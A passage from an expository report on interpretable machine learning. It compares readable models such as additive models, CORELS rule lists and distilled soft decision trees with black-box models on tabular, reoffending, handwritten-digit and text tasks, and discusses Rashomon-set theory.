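On the first three tasks, the code was practically as accurate as its teacher. It was slightly less accurate on the Chrome Web Store data, and about half of that loss came from two erratic curves that five segments could not fit. Distillation gave better results than direct training on three of the four tasks, although a better method of direct training might narrow that gap. The researchers fixed the positions of the bends before direct training because their attempts to learn them during training gave worse results.

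An additive model's curves can also be forced to move in only one direction. This might make sense for a credit score that should never get worse as a missed payment gets older. Constraining every curve this way, however, raised the error on the credit task from 3.494 to 3.693.

The additive form itself caused the larger loss of accuracy. Compared with the black box, the additive teacher had a 12% larger error on credit risk and was clearly worse at ranking search results. Adding pair terms, which it lacked, would probably have recovered some of that accuracy.

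### Which readable model does best on tables

Billa and colleagues published a much broader comparison of readable models in January 2026. They started with the 450 data sets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks and removed synthetic sets, tasks with more than two classes and a few other unsuitable sets. That left 137 regression sets, where the task is predicting a number, and 79 classification sets, where the answer is yes or no.

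They count sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but only twelve are distinct because four appear in both groups. They split each data set four ways, tuned each method with up to 50 trials and took the median test score. They limited decision trees to a depth of six to keep them readable.

In regression, the explainable boosting machine, a current version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used, had the best average rank. Symbolic regression, an additive model built from small neural networks, and polynomial regression with a penalty on extra terms formed the next group. When Billa and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, they found no statistically significant difference between the boosting machine, which uses dozens of curves, and symbolic regression, which produces a short formula.

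In classification, the boosting machine had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, did badly. The other methods performed similarly. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would do best from properties of the data, such as size and class balance. They mostly failed for classification but had more success for regression.

| Readable model | Where it does relatively well | Where it does relatively badly |
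|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | both kinds of task overall | regression with many inputs and few cases |
| Symbolic regression | small samples, curved relationships, many inputs | large samples |
| Linear regression with few inputs (lasso) | data with many inputs and few cases | curved relationships |
| Logistic regression | one input nearly separates the classes | no clear pattern |
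| Decision tree | curved relationships | nearly linear relationships |
| Nearest neighbours | no clear pattern | many inputs and few cases |

Symbolic regression is weak on large samples, seemingly because it favours short formulas. The formulas stayed short even when there were enough data to support longer ones. Tripling the search time on ten large data sets made almost no difference.

Billa and colleagues also tested the models out of distribution. For regression, they trained on examples whose answers fell within three quarters of the range and tested on those in the remaining quarter. The boosting machine, symbolic regression and the network-based additive model still ranked highest, while decision trees and polynomial regression dropped in rank. The ranking compares readable models only with each other, so a method can keep its rank even if its predictions become much worse.

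A search for the best small tree produced more compact but slightly less accurate trees than the usual method, and it took about a hundred times as much computing time.

### The gap to black boxes

This benchmark shows which readable model to try first, but not how much accuracy is lost by using it, because it includes no deep networks and no boosted trees that combine inputs freely. It also leaves out TabPFN, a network pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables to make predictions for new tables without further training.

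Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) are more cautious in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, a position paper with no measurements of its own. They consider additive models competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but expect them to lose accuracy where the answer depends on many inputs acting together. They also say that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tables, which makes boosted trees the harder test for a readable model.

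The measured gaps vary too much to support a single figure. The additive model lost nothing on pneumonia and practically nothing on readmission, but its error on credit risk was 12% larger than the black box's. The 2026 study of explanation methods in the previous section found a gap of 1.7 percentage points in AUC. None of these comparisons measures the gap to TabPFN. That gap could matter most on small tables, where additive models have been especially competitive. A hospital choosing a model today would have to compare an additive model, boosted trees and TabPFN on the same split of its own records.

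## Reoffending: short rule lists and why accurate simple models often exist

A list of three rules seems to predict whether a defendant will face another criminal charge as well as much more complicated models do. The list is also much shorter than the additive model for pneumonia, which has 56 terms.

American judges and parole boards use risk scores when deciding sentences and early release. One of the best known is COMPAS, a commercial score from Northpointe (now Equivant). It draws on more than 130 facts about a defendant, including survey answers about whether the parents separated and how often the defendant has moved, and the company keeps the calculation secret. In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black people as higher risk nearly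 twice as often as white people.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's data to find out whether a readable model could match COMPAS. They had complete records for 6,907 people who received a score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Within two years, 46% of them faced a new charge, so someone who predicts "no new charge" for everybody is right 54% of the time. Their program, CORELS (short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), produced this list:

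```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male, predict a new charge
else if age is 21–22 and prior offences are 2–3, predict a new charge
else if prior offences are more than 3, predict a new charge
else predict no new charge
```

The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. The list predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a 30-year-old man with three prior offences.

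Angelino and colleagues split the data into ten parts and tested lists on each part after training them on the other nine. Seven of the ten runs gave this list or a reordering of it, and the other three added a rule for ages 23–25. The lists' average test accuracy was 66.5%. COMPAS was 66.0% accurate when they counted a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. The difference is about 35 people out of 6,907, and accuracy varied by more than that between test sets, so the lists and COMPAS were effectively tied.

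Like COMPAS, the rule lists raise false alarms more often for Black defendants than for white ones, even though CORELS did not use race in any of its best lists when it had the option. The reason is easier to see here than in COMPAS. The list relies on age and past crimes, and Black defendants in these data were younger on average and had more past crimes, 4.4 compared with 2.6. Angelino and colleagues do not claim that their list is fair, only that people can argue about its fairness more easily.

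### How the search proves that no list scores better

CORELS weighs errors against size in the same way as the decision-tree methods in the first section. A list's score is its share of wrong predictions on the training data plus a penalty of λ for each rule, and the lowest score wins. With λ = 0.005, one more rule costs as much as about 31 wrong predictions. The program builds its rules from about 122 candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18–20". Five of these conditions already make about 25 billion different ordered lists, and a list can be longer than that. CORELS avoids checking most of them, using a method called branch and bound:

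1. Start with an empty list and record its score as the best so far.
2. Take a partial list and extend it by each unused condition in turn. Each rule predicts whatever outcome is more common among the people it catches.
3. For each extended list, add up the mistakes its rules have already made and the penalty for its length. This sum is a floor. Later rules can only add to it, because they never see the people whom earlier rules have caught.
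4. If the floor is no lower than the best score so far, discard the partial list and everything that begins with it. Otherwise, complete the list with a default prediction, update the best score if this one is lower, and keep the list for further extension.
5. When there are no partial lists left, the best list found is optimal.

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33.5% of cases wrong, for a score of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. A partial list of two rules has already misclassified 34.5% of all cases. Any list that starts with those two rules must score at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so CORELS can discard them all, including 1,685,040 lists of five rules.

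Further bounds raise the floor. The most useful one for the Broward data concerns people with identical records but different outcomes. If 100 people share every input and 40 of them face a new charge, any model that uses only those inputs will get at least 40 wrong. With this bound, CORELS typically found the best list in about a second and needed another minute to prove it was the best. Without it, the program ran for over two hours and used up its memory before finishing.

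The proof covers only the training score, for the chosen λ and conditions. Grouping ages differently might allow a better list, and the best list in training may not be the best on new people.

### What the tie with COMPAS means

COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it. The fact that short rule lists match its accuracy shows that courts may not need COMPAS, but is little evidence of how well a flexible learning method could do with the same information.

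Angelino and colleagues also compared CORELS with eight learning methods, including random forests and boosting, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This comparison is more relevant, but still a fairly easy test for CORELS, because they ran most of the methods with default settings, included no neural network, and gave the other methods simple yes-or-no inputs. If the inputs only record whether someone has more than three prior offences, a random forest cannot distinguish four offences from twenty any better than a rule list can.

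Even three inputs may be more than necessary. When the researchers allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS found the same two-rule list in all ten runs:

```
if prior offences are more than 3, predict a new charge
else if age is under 25 and prior offences are 2–3, predict a new charge
else predict no new charge
```

Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid got a similar result in 2018 with a weighted sum of the same two inputs. They also found that people without training predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as accurately as the statistical models did.

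That last finding depends heavily on the conditions of the experiment. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly identical results, but algorithms beat people on the three other datasets they tested. The gap was especially large when people were not told after each answer whether they were right. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more risk factors to work with. Dressel and Farid's result therefore does not show that people and algorithms predict reoffending equally well whatever information they have. Nor is it evidence against simple models, since the algorithm that beats people can be a simple model.

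### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, who worked on CORELS, generalises from results like these and calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. She writes that when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones.

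She supports this partly with her own experience. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. Tests on a fixed dataset don't measure this benefit. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

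Rudin also thinks published comparisons exaggerate the gap. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals and to leave out datasets on which it does badly.

She also describes what goes wrong when nobody can read the model. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this may not allow for it. If people mistype 1% of entries, 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. Explanations added afterwards can also mislead. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have used race even if COMPAS did not.

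Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This version seems easier to enforce, because a regulator can check a reported accuracy but would struggle to prove that no good readable model exists.

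She accepts that some applications may need a black box, though she has not come across one in her high-stakes work. She also says readable models can take more computing and expertise to build. Her evidence comes largely from projects she took part in, but a systematic review of reoffending prediction, *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, gives some support. It found that logistic regression performed similarly to more complex methods such as random forests.

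### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation of why accurate simple models may often exist starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

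R(F, θ) = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ,

where L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a margin that the user chooses. If the best model gets 33% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that gets at most 34% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

A large set of good models is more likely to contain a simple one. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, 500 of which are simple, and the simple ones are scattered at random. The chance that at least one good model is simple is above 99% if 1,000 of the models are good, but only about 5% if ten are.

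Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, so they prove another version that needs two conditions. Every good complicated model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must change its error only slightly. The first condition is often reasonable. For example, a staircase with six steps can stay within five percentage points of a risk curve that rises steadily from 20% to 80%. If both conditions hold and the Rashomon set is large enough, it must contain simple models.

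But it is hard to know in advance whether a particular dataset meets the conditions. Some of the theorems also assume that the Rashomon set contains a simple model when the set is defined by error on the whole population, which nobody can check from a sample. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking indirectly by running several standard methods and seeing whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model. The Broward data easily pass this test.

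### Why noise helps simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that one reason Rashomon sets are often large is noise, meaning chance in the outcomes themselves. For example, whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job next month, which no court record contains.

A small calculation shows part of the effect. Suppose chance flips each outcome with probability ρ. A model that was wrong with probability e is now wrong with probability

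ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e.

The table applies this to two invented models, neither of which changes as the noise increases.

| Outcomes flipped | Error of complicated model | Error of short rule list | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 10% | 14% | 22% | 8 |
| 30% | 32% | 36% | 4 |
| 40% | 41% | 43% | 2 |

If the Rashomon set has a margin of five points, the rule list is outside it when there is no noise and enters it once chance flips a quarter of the outcomes. Noise also makes the gap between the two models' error rates harder to measure. On a test set of 692 people, the same size as the test sets in the Broward experiment, the standard error of the complicated model's error rate rises from 0.8 points without noise to 1.8 points with 30% noise.

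Training makes the effect stronger, because a flexible model also fits the accidents in noisy data. Semenova and colleagues describe this as a path with four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
3. An analyst notices the gap on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models.
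4. A larger share of the simpler class is good, so an even simpler model may also do well.

They proved the first step for several kinds of noise and the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions. The fourth step holds because making a class more complex adds bad models much faster than good ones. They also measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and found that the ratios fell as the models became more complex.

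In another experiment, the researchers flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the good decision trees of limited depth. On average, the count rose as they added noise. The Broward data had among the most good trees even before they added any. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is supported mostly by experiments, not by tight mathematical bounds.

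### How far the argument goes

Two models may be equally accurate only because the outcome is hard to predict. In the last row of the table, the rule list is wrong about the underlying pattern three times as often as the complicated model, yet their measured errors are almost the same. Similarly, an accuracy of 66% in Broward, 12 points above the trivial prediction, is weak evidence that three rules capture what leads people to reoffend.

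Rudin's side can reasonably reply that a court needs predictions, not a theory of crime, so choosing the readable model loses no accuracy if no available model predicts better. That is convincing as long as the available models include some with better inputs. Reoffending that seems random given only age, sex and prior offences may be predictable from other facts, and a flexible model might use those facts better than a simple one. COMPAS uses many more facts without predicting better, but nobody fitted its formula to the Broward data. Angelino and colleagues did not train a flexible model on the survey answers, so their results don't show how much those answers could improve predictions.

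Noise makes an accurate simple model more likely to exist, but it also makes the choice between models more arbitrary for the people they are used to judge. Two equally accurate models can disagree about many individuals. In the 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average disagreement within a Rashomon set. With a margin of one point, the limit is 13% of cases if the best model has an error of 5%, but 47% if it has an error of 33%, as in Broward. Actual disagreement may be much lower. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but a defendant might object if one good model rates them as high risk and another as low risk.

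Recent work has stated the theory's conditions more clearly than it has tested them. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) says that accuracy and simplicity do not trade off if there is enough noise to produce a Rashomon effect and if simple models can represent the complex ones well enough. It does not specify how much noise is enough for a particular dataset. Results from two credit tasks are consistent with the theory. Readable models lost no accuracy when FICO's entrants predicted whether borrowers would default, which depends partly on luck. The additive model in the previous section had a 12% larger error than a black box when predicting a credit risk score, which probably involves less luck because the score is itself calculated.

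The theory gives little reason to expect an accurate simple model when a complicated function determines the outcome without noise, a case that *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) raises. Suppose the outcome is "yes" only when an odd number of 20 random yes-or-no inputs are "yes". A decision tree needs 1,048,576 leaves to predict this perfectly, and a tree that checks only 19 of the inputs does no better than guessing. A program can do it in one line by counting the "yes" inputs and checking if the total is odd. So whether an accurate simple model exists also depends on the type of model.

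Whether an accurate simple model exists also depends on the inputs. The Broward list can be short because the data already summarised each defendant's history as an age and a number of prior offences. Rudin limits her main claim to data of this kind and treats images as a harder case.

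## Handwritten digits: a network distilled into a decision tree

MNIST is a common first test on images. It contains 70,000 scanned handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels. It is one of the easiest image tasks, so a readable model that loses accuracy here will probably lose more on photographs. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a network on these digits and then used its outputs to train a decision tree. They hoped the tree would keep some of the network's accuracy while reaching each answer through a short series of decisions.

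### How a soft decision tree works

An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, which here would mean one pixel. Each inner node of a soft decision tree looks at the whole image. It multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p = σ(β × (w·x + b)).

Here x is the list of pixels, w is the node's weights and b is an offset. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. If w·x + b is 2, the image goes right with a probability of 88% when β = 1 and over 99.99% when β = 5.

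The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way there. An image that goes right at the first node with probability 0.9 and left at the next with probability 0.8 reaches that point with probability 0.72. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every digit k,

Q_k = exp(φ_k) ÷ (sum of exp(φ_j) over all ten digits j),

where the φ values are learned. A leaf gives the same ten probabilities to every image that reaches it. Frosst and Hinton call it a "bigot" because it never looks at the image.

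Training compares the leaves with a target distribution T, which for a plain label is 100% on the correct digit. For one image,

loss = − sum over leaves of [P_leaf × sum over digits of (T_k × log Q_k)],

where P_leaf is the probability of reaching the leaf. This follows the paper's description in words. The printed formula puts another logarithm around the sum, which cannot be right because the sum is negative. The user picks the depth in advance, and gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together, instead of choosing one split at a time.

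Left to itself, the training often got stuck with a node that sent nearly every image the same way. At that point σ is almost flat, so the node gets hardly any signal for improvement. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for lopsided nodes,

−λ × [0.5 × log a + 0.5 × log(1 − a)],

where a is the average share of a node's images that go right and λ sets the strength. Leaving out λ, a node with an even split pays 0.69, one with a 90:10 split pays 1.20, and one with a 99:1 split pays 2.31. The penalty halves with each level down the tree, because a node near the bottom may handle only two digits, one of them much more common there.

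To make a prediction, the tree uses only the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate, but explaining any prediction would then involve every node in the tree.

### What distillation added

Frosst and Hinton trained the distilled tree on soft targets, a mixture of the labels and the network's output probabilities, instead of the plain labels. They did the same on two other datasets. The task in one is to determine who won a game of Connect Four from a board position, and in the other to identify a capital letter from a list of measurements. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

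| Task | Teacher | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, depth 8 | 99.21 | 94.45 | 96.76 |
| Connect Four, depth 8 | not given | 78.63 | 80.60 |
| Letters, depth 9 | 95.9 | 78.0 | 81.0 |

On the 10,000 test digits, the network made 79 errors, the tree trained on labels 555 and the distilled tree 324. Distillation cut the tree's errors by about two fifths, but the distilled tree still made four times as many as the network. On letters, distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap between the tree and its teacher, a group of networks.

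Frosst and Hinton write in the abstract that the tree "generalizes better" than one learned directly from the data, but they also state that it does worse than the network. The experiment is good evidence that a teacher can improve a tree, but it provides no evidence that a tree can generalise better than its teacher.

### Is the tree readable?

A tree of depth eight has 255 inner nodes and 256 leaves. Each inner node has 784 pixel weights and an offset, and each leaf has ten values, so the total is

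255 × 785 + 256 × 10 = 202,735 numbers.

One prediction uses eight inner nodes, which together contain 6,280 of these numbers. That is too much arithmetic to do by hand, so the tree fails the simulatability test from the first section by a wide margin.

Frosst and Hinton want people to look at the weights instead. Each node's 784 weights form a picture the same size as the digit images, and an explanation is the series of pictures on the path to the leaf. This works well for some nodes, such as one near the bottom that only has to tell 3s from 8s. Its picture highlights the two gaps where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. A node near the top has to separate one group of digits from another, which is harder to see in a picture or put into words. The published pictures also come from a tree of depth four with 15 inner nodes, while the accuracy figures come from trees with 17 times as many.

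The Connect Four tree may be a better example of a readable model. Its first node roughly separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton conclude that these are two different kinds of game, a claim a player could check.

They did not test whether other people could use the pictures to predict what a tree would do. People may find this hard, because participants in the study of wine and mushroom models, described in the apartment section, made many mistakes with trees that had at most three simple questions. The digit tree seems partly readable, since a person can see which eight decisions led to an answer but can interpret only some of them.

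### Why a teacher's outputs can help

The extra information in a teacher's outputs is especially useful to a tree because few training examples reach each leaf. If 60,000 training images are spread evenly over 256 leaves, each leaf gets about 234. The outputs also show which digits look alike, for instance when the network gives an image a 90% probability of being a 3 and an 8% probability of being an 8.

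Soft targets can also remove some of the random noise in the labels. Suppose 40 similar training cases each have a 30% chance of a "yes". The share of "yes" labels among them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A teacher that gives each case a 30% probability removes this error, although the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. This benefit probably matters more for data such as hospital records than for digits, where the right answer is rarely in doubt.

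*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) mentions two other proposals. One is that a group of networks learns several cues for the same class and passes them on to a student that would have learned fewer on its own. The other is that distillation leads training towards solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the error, and that such solutions tend to generalise better.

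In 2018 Furlanello and colleagues distilled networks into "born-again" students of the same design. Suh and Jha note that such a student can beat its teacher. So when a readable student outperforms a network, as the wavelet model does in the section on lensing maps, the improvement might come from the student's simple form or from distillation itself. Distilling the teacher into another network of the same design would help to distinguish these explanations.

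Stanton and colleagues, discussed in the first section, also found that students often differed surprisingly from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them exactly. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of the optimisation. Frosst and Hinton do not report how often the distilled tree and the network agree, but the two models' accuracies imply a figure between 95.97% and 97.55%. Any model with the tree's accuracy would fall in the same range, so this high agreement is not evidence that the tree closely imitates the network. The tree's pictures therefore explain the tree well, but they are a much less certain guide to how the network works.

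### When distillation makes a small model worse

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, got a very different result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their teacher was a deep network with 84.5% accuracy. The students were shorter networks of a similar design, so the result is evidence about small models rather than readable ones.

| Student's size compared with teacher | Ordinary training | Distillation | Weighted examples |
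|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 73.2% | 65.8% | 76.3% |
| 1/3 | 75.8% | 70.1% | 78.5% |
| 1/2 | 78.8% | 73.4% | 81.5% |
| 2/3 | 79.9% | 77.3% | 82.1% |

Distillation made every student worse, and the smallest lost the most. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that distillation works best when the student is as deep as its teacher but thinner.

The set-up may have contributed, however. The teacher trained on 30,000 images and the students on another 20,000. According to figures in *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss, 2020), a follow-up that reuses these distillation results, the teacher's top answer was wrong for about 3,100 of the students' images. The description of the distillation mentions only the teacher's outputs, not the true labels that Frosst and Hinton mixed in. If the true labels were left out, the distilled students learned from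 thousands of wrong answers, while the other students had the right ones. The largest student's accuracy also moved up and down between 68% and 77% as the researchers changed the temperature, which suggests that the training was not working smoothly.

The last column shows the method that Dhurandhar and colleagues propose instead. It keeps the true labels but weights each training example by the teacher's confidence in its label, so that training emphasises examples the student has some chance of learning. Standard software for decision trees accepts such weights. On MNIST, the most accurate of five teachers reduced the error of a very small student by about 2%, while a teacher with far fewer parameters reduced it by 5%. The most accurate teacher was almost fully confident about nearly 98% of the images, so it gave them nearly equal weights.

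The researchers also tried a real decision tree. A chip factory wanted to predict whether an etching step would remove too much metal from a wafer, too little or the right amount. The data had 5,104 measurements for each of about 100,000 wafers, and the test set was the most recent 30%. The network was 91.2% accurate. A tree reached 74.3% with ordinary training, 75.6% with distillation and 77.1% with weighted examples. The engineer preferred a tree because he could understand it, but the best one was 14 percentage points less accurate than the network. This gap is much larger than in the pneumonia or reoffending cases, although these data are also tabular.

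The 2020 follow-up compared single trees trained on the true labels with single trees trained on the predictions of 100-tree ensembles. Across six small datasets and two kinds of ensemble, training on the predictions gave the same average error in eight of the 12 comparisons, a lower error in three and a higher error in one. This would be expected if the ensembles classified nearly all their training cases correctly, because their predictions would then be nearly all the same as the labels. Training trees on the ensembles' probabilities did no better overall.

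### Making part of a network readable

Another approach keeps the layers that process the pixels and makes only the final steps readable. This loses much less accuracy on photographs than replacing the whole network.

Neural-Backed Decision Trees, which Wan and colleagues introduced in 2020, replace a network's last layer with a tree of decisions. The tree puts classes with similar last-layer weights close together, so an early decision might separate animals from vehicles and a later one cats from dogs. Wan and colleagues report that these models match or beat ordinary networks on standard image datasets and do up to 16% better on unseen classes.

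The claim about unseen classes covers only broad categories. A model that has never seen a turtle can't name one, so the test is whether it puts the turtle with the animals. The tree has a node for that decision, while the ordinary network has to name one of its known classes, and its answer counts as correct if that class is an animal. The tree may well have learned a more general idea of an animal, but the test also suits its structure.

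A person can see that the model classified an input as "animal" before "cat", but not how the many layers of ordinary network before the tree produced the features used in that decision. The name "animal" is also the researchers' interpretation of a node, based on the classes below it.

Prototype networks make only part of their computation readable. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues classify a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. The model adds up the similarity scores for each species, and a person can see which patches matched and how much each match counted. But nobody can read how the network computes the similarity. Two patches may match because of the colour of a wing, its texture or the leaves behind it, and a person can't tell which from the picture alone.

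### Logic networks

Suh and Jha's logic networks, from the first section, have no such hidden part because they consist entirely of logic gates. Their study is a second test of distillation on the letter data. The teacher's balanced accuracy was 97.0%, the logic network's was 72.6% without distillation, and the four distilled versions scored between 70.0% and 75.5%. These scores are not directly comparable with Frosst and Hinton's because the metric and the models differ, but in both studies the student was far less accurate than the teacher.

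Each variant of distillation beat ordinary training on only 9 to 11 of the 20 datasets. Suh and Jha also tried 25 combinations of temperature and teacher weight on each dataset and found no pattern in which ones worked. Someone who distils a logic network therefore has to search for good settings each time, and may still gain nothing.

The small circuits can be readable. One model for hepatitis C uses only four of the 12 measurements and compares two counts of votes. For one patient, "disease" won by eight votes to seven. The disease votes came from a raised value of one liver enzyme and low values of two others, AST and GGT. AST and GGT usually rise when the liver is damaged, so a doctor would want to know why low values count towards disease. Test scores alone would not have revealed this problem, because the model classified this patient correctly and had a balanced accuracy of 93.6%.

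### When theory says a tree can be recovered

Boix-Adserà asks when a network can be converted into a tree efficiently. He defines distillation as a problem in which the algorithm receives the network itself, including its internal values, as well as sample inputs. His main result applies if two conditions hold. The network must behave exactly like some small tree, and a weighted sum of its internal values must be able to reproduce every partial path through that tree, such as "input 3 is yes and input 8 is no". An algorithm can then recover the tree:

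1. Start with an empty path and list the ways to add one condition.
2. For each candidate path, fit a weighted sum of the network's internal values to predict whether an input satisfies it.
3. Discard the paths that the weighted sums predict badly, and extend the others by one more condition.
4. When the paths are long enough, combine the surviving ones into the tree that agrees best with the network.

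Step 3 keeps the search manageable. Boix-Adserà trained networks to imitate random trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs, then tried to recover the trees from the networks. At depth five there are about 2.5 billion possible paths. The algorithm's trees were right on 97% to 100% of inputs after it tested about 540,000 of these paths, but on only 69% to 81% after it tested about 8,000.

These networks contained a small tree because the researcher put one there. He accepts that networks also learn functions that no small tree can represent. The digit network appears to have learned such a function, since even a tree with 200,000 weights made four times as many errors as the network. The theory would be more useful in practice if there were a quick way to tell, before attempting the conversion, whether a small tree can represent what a network has learned.

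Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies the reverse problem of making a network with one hidden layer imitate a tree. An ordinary tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box. Kumar proves that no such network can follow this jump exactly unless its weights grow without limit. Replacing each jump with a smooth σ curve does not remove the problem when a path has two or more splits in different directions. Blurring the whole tree removes it, but the bound on the weights then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

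The difficulty disappears if only the final yes or no matters. Kumar constructs a smooth score that reaches 1 inside the box and nowhere else, so applying a cut-off to the score reproduces the tree's decisions exactly with limited weights. A network and a tree can therefore agree on every decision while their scores differ near the boundaries. The proof does not cover deeper networks such as the digit teacher, but it gives a reason to compare probabilities as well as final answers when measuring how well a tree describes a network.

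## Text classification: word-weight models built with a language model

A single word, unlike a pixel, often means something by itself, so a text classifier that gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores is easy to follow. Readers can see that "dull" counted against a film and "superb" counted for it. But such a model can't account for how words change each other's meaning. With only one score for "not" and one for "bad", it will classify "not bad" as negative.

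The usual remedy is to score short phrases as well. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases, and most of the ones people use are rare. In one collection of sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases occur only once in the training data. A model can't learn a reliable score from one example, or any score for a phrase that is not in the training data. In *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023) use a language model to help score these rare and unseen phrases.

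### From vectors to a table of scores

Their main method, Aug-Linear, needs the language model only while it builds the table of scores.

1. Split each training text into words and short phrases.
2. Feed each word or phrase to the language model separately and take the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for it. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.
3. Add up the vectors of all the words and phrases in a text.
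4. Fit a single list of weights, w, that predicts the text's label from this sum.

For a task with two labels, the finished model is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w·φ(first phrase) + w·φ(second phrase) + …

where p is the probability of a positive review, b is a baseline and φ is the vector. Each product w·φ is a fixed number, so the program can store it in a table and make predictions without the language model. The length of w doesn't depend on how many phrases there are, and a rare phrase gets a sensible score if common phrases have similar vectors.

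Here is an invented example with vectors of only two numbers, w = (2, −1) and b = 0.2.

| Word or phrase | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| acting | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| not | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.4 |
| bad | (−0.5, 0.6) | −1.6 |
| not bad | (1.4, −0.2) | 3.0 |

If every other word and pair scores zero, "The acting was not bad" gets 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 − 1.6 + 3.0 = 1.3, which is a 79% probability of a positive review. Without the entry for "not bad", the total would be −1.7 and the probability 15%.

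Singh and colleagues trained a model for film reviews only on single words and word pairs, then compared its scores for three-word phrases with people's ratings of the same phrases. The rank correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for a plain word-count model trained directly on three-word phrases.

The table can be very long. One set of film reviews contains 108,800 different three-word phrases, so a person can check the entries behind one prediction but can't read the whole model. The readmission model in the pneumonia section had the same limitation.

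### Accuracy on four datasets

Most of the experiments used the language model BERT, which has about 110 million weights. Singh and colleagues used versions of BERT that had already been fine-tuned, or trained further, on each dataset's labels. The four datasets are financial news with three labels, two sets of film reviews with two labels (Rotten Tomatoes and SST2) and tweets with six emotion labels. The figures are accuracies in per cent. The row for BERT without fine-tuning comes from the 2022 version of the paper, *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*.

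| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Weighted word and phrase counts | 84.9 | 75.9 | 83.4 | 89.2 |
| Aug-Linear, BERT not fine-tuned | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 67.1 |
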